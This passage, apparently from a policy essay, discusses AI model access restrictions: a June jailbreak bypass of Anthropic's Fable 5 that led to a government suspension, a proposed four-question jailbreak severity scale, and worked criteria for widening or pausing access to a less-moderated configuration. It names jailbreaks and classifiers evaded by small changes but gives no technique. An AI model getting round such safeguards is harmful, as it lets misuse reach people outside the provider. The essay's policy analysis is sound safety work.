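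It is also hard to tell how much defenders have gained. The Hacker News reported that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had no interest in them. To find out which, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that people found without Mythos.

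In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking and fixing them was still slow. If so, more engineers to install patches would help more than a longer restriction.

The open-weight objection therefore weakens the case for limiting access to a small group for long. That doesn't mean the provider should release the least restricted version to everybody, since even a few weeks of limited access can matter for software that updates quickly. A short deadline is mainly a reason to admit defenders sooner and help them fix what they find.

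### Published conditions for widening and withdrawal

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release Mythos-level capabilities widely once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. This is a sensible condition for general release, but it has no numerical threshold, so two honest people could look at the June test results and disagree about whether Fable 5 had met it.

The same is true of the commitment in the European code of practice to restrict or withdraw a model if the company can't conclude that its risks are acceptable. The effect of that commitment depends largely on what counts as acceptable and who decides.

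Anthropic has published something closer to a set of criteria for tightening. After the suspension, it proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work for?
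- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second because the bypass was narrow. It still led to a worldwide suspension. A shared scale might have given the company and the government specific points to debate.

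One reason for caution, however, is that Anthropic proposed the scale after the event, and the scale makes the government's response look excessive. Another is that the scale doesn't yet specify which score should lead to which response, except for the most severe jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms one of those, but its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so considerable harm would occur before the fixes began.

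In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied that rule to everyone. It wanted a transparent, fair and clear legal process based on technical facts. A company's decisions to widen access could reasonably meet the same standard.

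### What usable criteria would contain

Suppose a provider has a less-moderated configuration that writes graphic violence for novels and games. It has approved 600 customers and wants to admit several thousand more like them. Its criteria might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum exposure | 600 customers who each use the configuration regularly for three months |
| Maximum confirmed misuse | One customer with minor misuse, none with serious misuse |
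| Working shut-off | Test accounts lose access within ten minutes |
| Review date | Six months after launch |
| Who decides | A named safety lead, with an outside reviewer who can object |

Only active customers should count toward exposure. If 200 of the 600 never send a request, the provider has evidence about only 400. With no cases of misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate would be about 0.75% instead of 0.5%.

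Under the misuse limit, if one customer in 100 would misuse the configuration and monitoring caught them all, the trial would pass about 2% of the time. If one in 1,000 would misuse it, the provider would wrongly hold access back about 12% of the time.

A provider could also pass by not looking hard for misuse. One way to prevent this is to mix 50 invented examples of misuse into the records and require reviewers to catch at least 45. The provider would then have a rough measure of how much real misuse the reviewers miss.

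Providers need to be able to shut off a model for a single customer, region or product, as well as for everyone. Anthropic showed in June that it could disable a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but it had no reliable way to turn off access only for the people the order covered. A provider that can only shut off access for everyone will be reluctant to do so over a small problem.

If too few customers have joined by the six-month review to judge the results, access should stay as it is by default, because a lack of evidence isn't a reason to widen it. The provider should also have to explain why the restriction is still worth keeping. Otherwise a limit that began as a short trial can last for years because nobody is responsible for ending it.

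The person who decides whether to relax or tighten restrictions shouldn't have a sales target that depends on the decision. A safety lead inside the company may be enough for a configuration that writes violent fiction, provided that they publish their reasons. The case for letting an independent body block the decision is much stronger for a configuration that can attack a power grid, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company.

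A provider should need less evidence to pause access temporarily than to widen it. One credible report of serious misuse could justify suspending the customer involved while reviewers investigate, even though no single report could show that the configuration is safe for thousands of others. The provider should also set criteria for ending the pause. A new classifier that blocks the reported technique may be enough if the technique was narrow, but if testers can get past the classifier with small changes, the provider has blocked only the example in the report.
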